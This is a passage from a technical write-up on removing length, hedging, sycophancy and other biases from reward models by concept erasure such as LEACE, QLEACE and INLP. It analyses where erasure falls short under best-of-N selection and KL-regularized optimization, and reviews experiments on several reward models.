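This λ is the slope from regressing the reward on the probe's output. A developer could get the same result as LEACE by fitting a linear probe for length, regressing the reward on the probe's output, and keeping the residual. With several concepts, the regression becomes a multiple regression on all the probes' outputs.

Except for a constant, which affects neither best-of-N nor the optimal policy, this is the form R − λS that Papadatos and Freedman used against sycophancy. They chose S and λ differently. Their S comes from a probe trained as a classifier with a sigmoid output, and they remove the sigmoid after training to get an unbounded score. For open-ended answers, the probe's input is the average activation over all tokens, while the reward head uses only the last token, so subtracting λS is not exactly the same as editing the head.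 To set λ, they generated 32 responses to each prompt in a set of poems and scaled λS so that its standard deviation was on average 0.75 times that of the reward.

That rule sets the size of the penalty regardless of how much the reward depends on sycophancy. If S were a least-squares probe and the spreads were the same for every poem, the penalty would cancel the covariance only when the reward and the probe correlated at 0.75. A correlation of 0.3 would become about −0.43, so the corrected reward would favour responses with lower probe scores for sycophancy. A developer who wants to discourage sycophancy may well want this, but it is a different goal from neutrality.

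Lamparth and colleagues analyse a third version, which subtracts a multiple of the measured feature from the reward. The multiple is the feature's coefficient in a regression of the reward on several features at once. For length, this coefficient describes how the reward changes with length when other features, such as confidence, are held fixed. The subtraction makes the coefficient zero, but the reward can still covary with length. If the reward still favours confidence and confident answers tend to be long, long answers still score higher on average. LEACE removes this remaining covariance too.

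### Equal averages and unequal tails

Zero covariance makes the average rewards of the two groups equal, but selection depends on the highest rewards. Suppose long and short responses are equally common and their corrected rewards are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for long responses and 1 for short ones. About 9.1% of long responses then have a reward above 2, compared with 2.3% of short ones, so 80% of the responses above 2 are long. Above 3, 94% are long. As best-of-N compares more candidates, the highest reward tends to increase, and the selected response is more often long.

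*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies this problem for candidates such as job applicants. In its model, two groups have the same distribution of true quality, but the decision maker's estimates are noisier for one group, so high estimates in that group are more often due to luck. If quality in the example above had a standard deviation of 1 for both short and long responses, scores for short responses would be exact and the extra spread among long ones would be noise. A short response with a score of 3 would then have a quality of 3, but a long one with the same score would have an expected quality of 1.33. If long responses actually vary more in quality, however, choosing more of them is correct.

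For the KL-regularized optimum, the relevant quantity is the average of exp(r/β) in each group, because the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confounder by the ratio of the two averages. The logarithm of such an average is

mean/β + variance/(2β²) + terms in higher powers of 1/β.

Erasure makes the first term equal in both groups and does not change the others. When β is large, the first term dominates, so the guarantee is quite useful. As β falls, the variance matters more. With standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, the share of long responses at the optimum rises from 50% to 65% at β = 1 and to 92% at β = 0.5.

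### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

In the next example, erasure has no effect. The activation has two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A response has the confounder when its two coordinates have the same sign, and the reward is x₁ + x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Confounder | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | no | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | no | 0 |

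The average activation is (0, 0) both with and without the confounder, so c = 0. The data therefore already satisfy linear guardedness, so LEACE returns every activation unchanged. The difference of means is zero, so it gives no direction to project out. The average reward is zero in both groups, but its variance is 4 with the confounder and 0 without it.

Best-of-N picks a response with the confounder whenever at least one candidate scores 2. It also does so in the rare case where every candidate scores −2. The probability is

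1 − (3/4)^N + (1/4)^N,

which is 50% for one candidate, 69% for four and 99% for sixteen. At the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1, the four responses have weights e², e⁻², 1 and 1, so the share with the confounder is (e² + e⁻²)/(e² + e⁻² + 2), or 79%.

For two candidates, the formula still gives 50%, so a response with the confounder beats one without it exactly half the time. A benchmark that compares responses in pairs would therefore show no preference for the confounder, even though best-of-16 almost always selects a response with it.

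*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) provides a precedent for this arrangement. It places four clusters of points in the four quadrants of a plane and gives opposite quadrants the same label. No linear classifier of the label beats a constant guess, but a four-class linear classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. Each class score is linear and reveals nothing about the label by itself, but picking the highest of the four scores does. Similarly, a reward is linear in the activations, but information about the confounder can become available when best-of-N takes a maximum or the optimal policy takes an exponential. A nonlinear rule can even recover the confounder from the reward alone, since a score of 2 or −2 means that it is present and a score of 0 means that it is absent.

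A head that used only one of the coordinates would give both groups the same distribution of rewards, but with half the variance. LEACE would not produce this head, because the original head already has zero covariance with the confounder. The example also doesn't show whether the increase is harmful. If x₁ + x₂ were the true quality, the best responses would be ones with the confounder, though a developer who wanted to keep the confounder's share at 50% would still have failed.

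### New prompts and optimized policies

The guarantee holds only for the fitting data, so the corrected reward can still covary with the concept on other responses. Fein and colleagues fitted a length correction on grade-school mathematics, where some newer reward models penalized long correct answers, and applied it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that also covers chat and safety. In one Llama-based reward model, longer responses on the benchmark already tended to score higher, and the correction raised the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.267 to 0.305. They had expected a small increase because the correction was meant to undo a penalty on length. But the increase moved the correlation further from zero, so by that measure the correction made the reward slightly worse on the new data.

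Even on the fitting data, zero covariance across pooled prompts can hide a dependence within each prompt. The covariance over all responses is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance between the prompts' averages, and the two can cancel. For example, answers of 100 and 200 words to an easy question might score −0.25 and 0.75, while answers of 300 and 400 words to a hard one score −0.75 and 0.25. The overall covariance between reward and length is zero, but for each question the longer answer scores one point higher, so best-of-N would always pick it.

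Optimization then changes the distribution again, but in one idealized case zero covariance is enough to keep the erased feature's average fixed. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the reference model's activations are normally distributed and the feature is a linear function of them. Under the optimal policy, the activations then have the same normal distribution with a shifted mean. Lamparth and colleagues use this to calculate that a feature's average moves by its covariance with the reward divided by β. If LEACE is fitted on the reference model's responses to that prompt, this covariance is zero, so the erased feature's average does not change at any β.

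The four-point example shows how much the result depends on normal activations. Its covariance is also zero, but the share with the confounder grows by roughly 0.5/β² when β is large. That is half a percentage point at β = 10, while the formula for normal activations predicts no change. Real activations need not be normal, and a developer usually fits one correction for all prompts. The average of the erased feature is also only one property of the policy. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere.

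### Association and effect

Covariance describes how features and rewards vary together, which doesn't tell us how the reward would change if the same answer were longer. Suppose the reward equals quality q, which is 1 or −1, and the activations also contain length ℓ, which is 1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. If q and ℓ have a correlation of 0.5, long answers score higher on average only because they are better on average. LEACE changes the reward from q to q − 0.5ℓ. The new reward has zero covariance with length, but it gives a long answer one point less than a short answer of the same quality.

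Best-of-16 with the original reward would choose a long response 75% of the time, which is the share of long responses among the good ones. With the corrected reward, it would choose one only about 12% of the time, because short good answers now score highest. The correction has added a length penalty to a reward that did not depend on length.

Erasure can also make the opposite error and miss a reward for length. If long answers tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality, the reward q + 0.5ℓ would have zero covariance with length. Erasure would not change it, even though lengthening any answer would raise its score by a point.

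In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested how far the two quantities can diverge. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. The average reward of the vowel reviews fell as the number of typos grew, although beginning with a vowel should have almost no effect on the score. An eraser fitted on these reviews would treat the difference as part of the "vowel" concept, and could remove some of the reward model's legitimate penalty for typos.

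Reber and colleagues instead estimate the causal effect by asking a language model to rewrite each response, changing only the chosen attribute. The model also corrects typos without being asked, so they have it rewrite each response a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. Both contain the rewriter's usual corrections, so these cancel. In the typo experiment, the estimate stayed close to zero however many typos they added. The proof that the method works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect.

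On several widely used reward models, this method gave much smaller effects of length than the difference in average reward did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. If so, a correction that sets the difference in averages to zero would often remove more than the reward model's actual response to length.

The choice of fitting data can narrow this gap. Fein and colleagues' contrast pairs come closer to a causal comparison than natural responses do, but they use single rewrites, so the length direction also captures other changes the rewriting model tends to make. Fitting the direction on first and second rewrites would cancel much of this effect. Liu and colleagues address the same problem by training a separate component to absorb the changes common to all their rewrites.

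Even a perfect causal estimate would only measure the confounder's average effect on the reward. In the four-point example, changing x₂ so that its sign matches that of x₁ raises the reward by 2 when x₁ is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x₁ is −1. The average effect is zero, but best-of-N still favours the confounder because the responses whose reward rises are the ones that end up ranked highest.

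## What nonlinear readers can still recover

Equal averages stop a linear predictor from detecting a concept, but a predictor with even one nonlinear step can still use differences in spread or in how coordinates combine. Whether this matters depends on what the model does with the activations after erasure. A fixed linear head only computes a weighted sum, so the surviving information can affect selection only through the shape of the reward distribution, as in the four-point example. A later layer, a nonlinear reward head or a new round of training can use that information in many more ways.

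### The position of the eraser

Erasure is safest directly before the linear head, after every nonlinear step. Many language models end with a normalization step that divides each activation vector by a measure of its magnitude, and even this can undo an earlier erasure. Suppose two long responses have the activations (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and two short ones both have (1, 1). Both groups average (1, 1), so linear guardedness holds. After division by the magnitude, the first coordinate averages 0.12 for the long responses and 0.71 for the short ones, so a linear head can again give the two groups different average scores.

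If the edit is made at an earlier layer, later layers can rebuild the concept. In the four-point example, two hidden units that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂) are enough. Their sum is 2 for responses with the confounder and 0 for the rest, so the confounder is linearly readable again in the next layer. A reward head with its own hidden layer, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can do the same. If the head was trained before the erasure, its weights are not tuned to the surviving information, but the theorems about LEACE do not limit how it responds to that information.

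To stop later layers from rebuilding an erased concept, *LEACE* uses concept scrubbing, which fits a separate eraser at every layer. It erases the concept at the first layer, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits a new eraser on the result, and so on. If a layer turns nonlinear information about the concept into a linear direction, the next eraser removes that direction. The argument for using only linear erasers is that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces. But as *LEACE* acknowledges, a network may still use a concept that a class of predictors can't find, unless those predictors are expressive enough relative to the network. A layer with an MLP is more expressive than a linear predictor, so it can compute the concept internally and act on it before the next eraser is applied.

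Scrubbing also raised LLaMA's prediction loss. A reward model with a linear head doesn't need scrubbing, because after an edit at the last layer there is no later layer that could reconstruct the concept.

### Two labels and many labels

Ravfogel and colleagues studied log-linear guardedness, including what happens when a developer erases a concept from a model's activations and then trains a log-linear classifier on them for another task. Log-linear classifiers apply a logistic or softmax function to weighted sums. Even if no log-linear classifier can predict gender from the erased activations, the predictions of one trained to classify professions might still reveal gender.

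For a yes/no concept and a task with two labels, a theorem limits how much a label predicted by a linear threshold on the activations can leak about the concept. The theorem covers concept predictors that output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a linear boundary the activation lies. If no such predictor gains more than ε of information about the concept from the activations, none gains more than ε from the label. Information here means the reduction in log loss compared with the best constant guess. The bound holds because a predictor that uses the label amounts to another linear threshold on the activations, which the assumption already covers.

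LEACE does not guarantee that this assumption holds. It prevents ordinary linear predictors from lowering their log loss, but a predictor with a hard threshold may still do so. In the earlier example with one outlier in each group, a classifier that accepts positive values accepts three of the four long responses but only one of the four short ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a bound based on accuracy, for data in which the concept is present half the time. If no linear classifier predicts the concept with accuracy more than ε above chance, the gap in acceptance rates between the two groups plus the gap in rejection rates is at most 4ε. In the example, ε is 0.25 and the two gaps add up to 1, so the bound cannot be tightened. Developers who keep all responses above a reward threshold should therefore check how accurately a linear classifier can predict the concept, because a test based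 on log loss can miss this kind of leak.

With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely, as it does for the four clusters described earlier. Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally that if linear boundaries divide the activation space into regions and a yes/no concept has the same value throughout each region, some multiclass classifier recovers almost the whole bit of information about the concept, even if the activations are linearly guarded.

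They tested both results on biographies, using BERT activations after erasing gender with RLACE, a method that trains a projection against a linear adversary. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary two-label classifiers leaked little about gender. Classifiers trained to leak it revealed somewhat more, because RLACE's erasure did not carry over perfectly to held-out data. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender perfectly. Those labels were arbitrary categories optimized to reveal gender, so the experiment shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that a normal profession classifier would leak as much.

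A reward model may have several heads, for example for helpfulness, correctness and safety. If a developer adds their scores with fixed weights, the total is still a weighted sum of the activations, so the guarantees for a single head also apply to it. They may not hold if the scores are combined nonlinearly. Suppose that in the four-point example one head returns x₁, another returns x₂, and the developer uses the lower score as a cautious estimate of quality. Responses with the confounder then score 1 or −1, which averages 0, while responses without it always score −1. The combined reward favours the confounder by one point on average, although neither head does so alone. Using the higher score would penalize the confounder by the same amount.

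Weights that depend on the prompt are a milder case, because the reward for any one prompt is still a single weighted sum. But erasing the concept over all prompts together may leave some covariance with it within each prompt, and the weights can pick up a different part of that covariance for each prompt. These conclusions follow from the mathematics and have not been confirmed by Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, which tested classifiers rather than reward models.

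### Matching covariances as well as averages

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theory of LEACE from linear predictors to polynomial ones. If the classes have the same means and covariance matrices, no quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, and for log loss the converse also holds. Matching covariances would help a reward model by giving the reward the same variance with and without the confounder. When β is large, this variance is the largest term that linear erasure leaves uncontrolled.

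QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, giving all classes the same mean and covariance with the smallest possible mean squared change. In one dimension, with two equally frequent classes, the shared standard deviation is the average of the original two. If the rewards of long and short responses had standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, QLEACE would set both to 1.25. Like the oracle version of LEACE, QLEACE requires the class label of every new response.

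Quirke and Belrose erased class information from three sets of small images, trained networks to recognize the classes anyway, and measured how much harder the task had become. Their measure, description length, is the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data, so a higher value means slower learning. Besides LEACE and QLEACE, they tested two other quadratic methods:

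- ALF-QLEACE first applies LEACE, then projects out the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. It treats every image the same way, so it needs no labels for new images, but it removes only some of the quadratic information.
- A gradient-based method adjusts the training images directly until their averages and covariances nearly match. It produces no map that a developer could apply to new data.

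The table gives their average description lengths for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with normalized pixel values. MLP and LeNet are simple networks, while ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 are more modern image classifiers.

| Network | No erasure | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
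| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE slowed learning in the simple networks more than LEACE did, but ConvNeXt V2 learned far faster from QLEACE-edited images than from the originals. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. In both modern networks, the loss stayed high for about 16 epochs, then dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Backfiring also occurred in MLPs with two or three layers on another dataset.

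QLEACE can backfire because it uses the class label to choose the map, which can leave a trace of the label in the data. Suppose one class takes the values −1 and 1, and the other takes −1, 0 and 1, each equally often. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.82, and QLEACE changes both to 0.91. The first class now takes the values ±0.91, and the second takes 0 and ±1.11. Before the edit, a value of 1 could have come from either class, but now every value identifies its class. Something similar happens with images because pixel values have a fixed range, which each class's map stretches differently. A reward model's activations don't have sharp limits like these, so backfiring may be weaker there, but Quirke and Belrose did not test this.

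ALF-QLEACE can't add label information in this way. In most experiments, though, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. The researchers suspected that removing high-variance directions makes the remaining data easier to learn from, but a test with normalized pixels was inconclusive. The gradient-based method slowed learning in every type of network without backfiring.

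Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods but still consider LEACE reliable, because it slowed learning across all their models and datasets. Widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons did not remove the effect. "Reliable" here means only that LEACE makes a concept harder to learn, not impossible. In the table, it raises ConvNeXt V2's description length by only 0.11, which is within the reported uncertainty, so that network learned the classes almost as quickly even though no linear predictor could classify the erased images.

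Training a reward model further after erasing length can let the model use length again. If developers erase length at an intermediate layer and then train the layers above it, those layers can learn to use the nonlinear information about length that remains, wherever it helps predict preferences. If they train the layers below the eraser, the network can learn to encode length along a different direction from the fixed one the eraser removes. Neither problem arises if they retrain only a linear head on the erased activations, because the head's output then has zero covariance with length on the data used to fit the eraser, whatever weights the head learns.

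### Erasers that aim for full independence

A concept is completely gone from the activations only if they are statistically independent of it, so that no predictor of any kind can beat guessing. Linear erasure can fall short of this even when it is applied to a rich set of nonlinear features computed from the activations with a kernel. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this blocks linear predictors that use those features, but a predictor that applies a further nonlinear function to them can still succeed.

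The erasure method Obliviator minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of the activations can covary with functions of the concept. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the activations and the concept are independent. In the four-point example, the product x₁x₂ is 1 with the confounder and −1 without it, so HSIC detects a dependence that ordinary covariance misses. Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce HSIC while keeping other information accessible, realigns the resulting features, and repeats both steps many times.

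Akbari and colleagues tried to recover gender from biographies and race from tweets after erasure, using several nonlinear classifiers and recording the highest accuracy. On BERT representations fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset. On unmodified representations, it left accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced accuracy to about chance in both settings.

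This can remove a lot of useful information, but the amount varies. When given profession labels, Obliviator erased gender from the language model DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting professions. The loss was larger for BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles two concepts, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. They also varied the share of African-American English among happy and sad tweets, and found that erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when the imbalance was greater. Preference data in which good answers are usually long have the same kind of imbalance.

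Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs it. Their decoder receives both the code and the value of the concept, so the code only needs to contain the rest of the information in the input. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between code and concept. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no other independent representation retains more information about the input. Training isn't guaranteed to meet either condition, so the theorem may not apply to a trained eraser.

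In experiments, the autoencoder preserved more information about profession than Obliviator did. When gender accuracy on BERT representations was near chance, at about 56%, a classifier predicted professions with 74% accuracy after the autoencoder was applied. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was about 61% when the method had access to profession labels and 56% when it did not. On representations from a small LLaMA model, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was also higher, at about 63%.

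The theorem assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, an assumption that often fails when the concept is length. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when the two are entangled, no method can erase one and fully preserve the other, although in a simulation small departures from independence did little harm. For a reward model, full independence would give long and short responses the same distribution of rewards, including in the upper tail. This would fix the unequal tails, but if long answers were better on average, the reward could no longer reflect that. Linear erasure has a weaker form of the same problem, since it equalizes only the averages.

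Both methods also output a new representation that the existing reward head can't use. A developer could train a new head on it, but would lose the main convenience of linear erasure. With the autoencoder, the developer could instead decode every response with the same concept value, such as "short", and give the result to the old head. If the code is independent of length, so is the decoded activation, because the code is the only input to the decoder that varies with the response. Simai and colleagues used the decoder to change the concept in a representation, for example to make generated text less toxic, but did not try it for scoring. During generation, they added the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation so that reconstruction errors would not accumulate. The result still contains the original activation, so the independence guarantee no longer applies.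 A reward model needs only one decoded activation per response, so it could use that activation directly and keep the guarantee.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead learns a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, on the grounds that nonlinear erasure functions may damage unrelated information. A projection suits a reward model better because a developer could absorb it into the linear head, as with LEACE. But the paper describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. A projection can only delete directions, and it may have to delete many of them to remove a concept that depends on a combination of many coordinates.

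### The INLP test on five reward models

The evidence from reward models is more limited. Fein and colleagues ran one round of INLP on the final activations of five reward models and used logistic regression to detect each bias before and after the projection. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example from one class higher than a random example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

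The table shows the AUC before and after the projection. "Position" is where the chosen answer appeared in a list, and "style" is how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing.

| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Position | Type of agreement | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
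| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases that a single direction mostly captures, while agreement and style are more complex. They consider length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B a partial exception, since this small model may encode it along several directions.

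The figure of 0.770 is weaker evidence than it seems that Skywork-Qwen-0.6B encodes length in several directions. The classifier trained after the projection is also linear, so it detects linear information that INLP failed to remove. A poor choice of direction could produce the same result. In the earlier two-coordinate example, one round of INLP lowers the AUC for length only from 1 to 0.75, although a single projection along the difference of means is enough. Repeating the test with a difference-of-means projection or LEACE would help to separate these explanations.

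The low values, such as 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, show that a linear classifier found almost nothing, but they don't rule out that a nonlinear one could find more. In the four-point example, every linear classifier has an AUC of 0.5 even before any erasure.

The figures for style don't clearly support the division into simple and complex biases either. Style was harder to detect than length before the projection, but afterward its AUC fell to between 0.534 and 0.537 in four of the five models. Length's AUC came that close to chance only in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

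The agreement labels distinguish responses that agree with a user's wrong claim from responses that agree with a correct one. Since all of the responses agree, the agreement column can't show whether a reward model encodes agreement as a direction. The low initial values suggest that a linear classifier struggles to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement. This fits with Fein and colleagues' attempt to erase agreement, which often reduced both kinds.

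Fein and colleagues do not state whether they calculated the AUC on held-out examples. With about 500 examples and thousands of dimensions, a lightly regularized classifier could separate its own training data even after losing one direction, so values near 0.5 suggest held-out data or strong regularization. Fein and colleagues suggest that values below 0.5, such as 0.378, may reflect redundant encoding, but the split between training and test data could also explain them. If a projection makes the class averages equal over a whole dataset, any difference that remains in the training part has the opposite sign in the test part, so a classifier trained on one part tends to rank the other in the wrong order.

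### Testing activations and rewards separately

Fein and colleagues ran no nonlinear probes, so their results don't show how much information about length or hedging survives in nonlinear form. To find out, a researcher could fit the eraser on one set of prompts, train kernel and MLP probes on erased activations from a second set, and measure their performance on a third. Training the same probes on unerased activations would show how much the erasure removed, and training them with shuffled labels would show chance performance. Akbari and colleagues report the most successful of several probes, which is sensible here because one weak probe can make any eraser look effective. Simai and colleagues add a permutation test, which checks whether the HSIC between representation and concept is larger than it would be with shuffled labels.

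For best-of-N, the labels should compare responses to the same prompt, because a probe that predicts length across different prompts may only be detecting that some questions call for longer answers. Even a careful probe can't prove that the information is gone. If it succeeds, the information survives, but it may fail because it was too weak or had too little data.

If the reward head is linear and stays fixed, a probe can recover the feature even if the reward doesn't depend on it. A more relevant test compares the rewards of responses with and without the feature for each prompt, including their variance and upper quantiles as well as their averages. A researcher could also record how often the best-of-N winner has the feature as N increases. Fein and colleagues' tables give average reward changes for preferred and rejected responses, which don't show whether the tails differ.

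Such a test would need little new data, since Fein and colleagues already have 64 responses to each of their 512 open-ended test prompts. With one winner per prompt, the share of winners with a feature would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 60% would be easy to detect. Where correctness is known, as in mathematics, the researcher should also compare the quality of the winners to distinguish noise in the rewards from real differences in quality.

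The two tests can give different results. If an MLP probe can predict length but the upper quantiles match, the surviving information is harmless to best-of-N with that head, at least for the values of N and the prompts tested. It would matter again if the developer replaced the head with an MLP or trained later layers on the erased activations. If the probes fail to predict length but long responses still dominate the highest rewards, the probes were too weak, because the reward is a function of the activations and already predicts length.

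## Experiments that erase length, hedging, position and agreement

Fein and colleagues ran the broadest test of erasure on reward models, correcting five models for several biases. For each bias, they projected out the difference-of-means directions fitted on their contrast pairs. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline, but started from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The other two models are AllenAI-Llama-8B, which is also recent, and DeBERTa, which dates from 2023 and was trained without any measures to counter length bias.

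Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so researchers can see when a bias leads a reward model to pick a wrong answer. This is hard to establish for essays or advice. The questions come from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

### Length

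For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a small language model attempt each mathematics question 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which were about equally long, and had the same model write a longer version of the correct one, about 2.6 times as long. Each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with both versions of the correct one. Length can hardly affect the comparison with the short version, so if length makes no difference in the other comparison either, the reward model should pick the correct solution equally often in both.

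The length bias had different signs in different models. DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was long, but only about half the time when it was short. Several of the newer models did worse on the long version, so padding a correct solution could make them prefer a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attributed this to overcorrection from training data curated against verbosity. The projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on the short ones. A projection can correct both kinds of model because it removes the length component whether the head gives it a positive or a negative weight, whereas a fixed penalty on length would have made the newer models worse.

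In DeBERTa, the same correction lowered accuracy on long correct solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%. The model had been choosing these solutions because they were long, and it was already at chance on the short ones. Without the length cue, it was near chance on both. The correction worked, but a developer who monitored only overall accuracy would have rejected it.

These figures come from the same kind of rewritten solutions used to define the direction, which is the easiest case for the method. The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes into some explanations while keeping the final answer. If so, part of the penalty on long solutions was justified.

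On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between reward and length, pooled over all responses, fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa but rose in all four newer models. The largest rise was in AllenAI-Llama-8B (0.369 to 0.441), followed by the rise already described in Skywork-Llama-8B and smaller ones in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (0.465 to 0.496) and Skywork-Qwen-8B (0.296 to 0.305). Fein and colleagues count only the AllenAI increase as significant because the confidence intervals overlap for the other three, but checking for overlap is a weak test when both correlations come from the same responses. The printed interval for Skywork-Llama-8B after correction must contain an error, since it runs from 0.256 to 0.298 and excludes the estimate of 0.305.

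A pooled correlation can't show whether the increases do any harm. Long responses on this benchmark may be better, in which case a higher correlation could be harmless. But if the models overrate length in chat, a correction fitted on mathematics makes that bias worse.

### Hedging

A reward model that can answer a question should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, and either one to a wrong answer. If both answers are wrong, it should prefer the hedged one. Fein and colleagues tested whether models follow this order by adding the hedging phrase from their contrast pairs to some answers. Before correction, the models usually preferred the direct version of an answer even when the answer was wrong. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

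The clearest measure of the bias against hedged answers is the fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one is not. Averaged over the four datasets, the projection reduced this penalty from 27.1 percentage points to 0.8 in Skywork-Llama-8B, from 22.6 to 0.5 in AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 23.1 to 1.8 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In the other two models the penalty became slightly negative, going from 30.6 to −1.5 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and from 9.4 to −3.6 in DeBERTa. This is the study's strongest result, because the penalty shrank in all five models and what remained was small compared with the original.

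A correction that simply rewarded hedging would also shrink the penalty, so Fein and colleagues checked whether the corrected models favour hedging mainly where they are wrong. They split the questions by whether a model ranked the direct correct answer above the wrong one. The table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct correct answer to its hedged version, before and after the projection.

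| Dataset | Questions ranked correctly | Questions ranked incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 100.0% → 59.9% | 100.0% → 50.8% |
| MMLU | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |
| PlausibleQA | 98.8% → 74.3% | 87.2% → 23.1% |
| BigBench | 93.1% → 58.6% | 91.4% → 47.3% |

Before the projection, the model scored direct answers above hedged ones almost regardless of whether it had ranked the question correctly. After the projection, this preference differs between correctly and incorrectly ranked questions, by a large amount on PlausibleQA and a small amount in mathematics. Part of the difference is built into the comparison, because the score of the direct correct answer determines both whether the question counts as correctly ranked and whether that answer beats its hedged version. A score that is high by chance makes both outcomes more likely. Sorting the questions by the scores of reworded answers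 would show how much of the difference reflects the model's knowledge.

The table also shows a drawback of the projection. On questions it ranks correctly, Skywork-Llama-8B now scores the hedged version of a correct answer higher than the direct version in roughly 26% to 41% of cases, compared with at most 7% before. The projection removed much of the reward for directness, which is desirable when the answer is correct.

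All the pairs use the same hedging phrase, so the direction might have represented little more than those words. To check, Fein and colleagues took 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which the projection changed a reward model's choice, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10. The average was 2.40 for the responses preferred before the projection and 3.29 for those preferred after it. The difference is statistically clear, so the direction does extend to other ways of expressing doubt, but the ratings don't measure whether the new choices were better.

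### Stated confidence

Fein and colleagues also appended a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model should favour "high" more often on questions it gets right. The table gives the rank correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness at different projection strengths α.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
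|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

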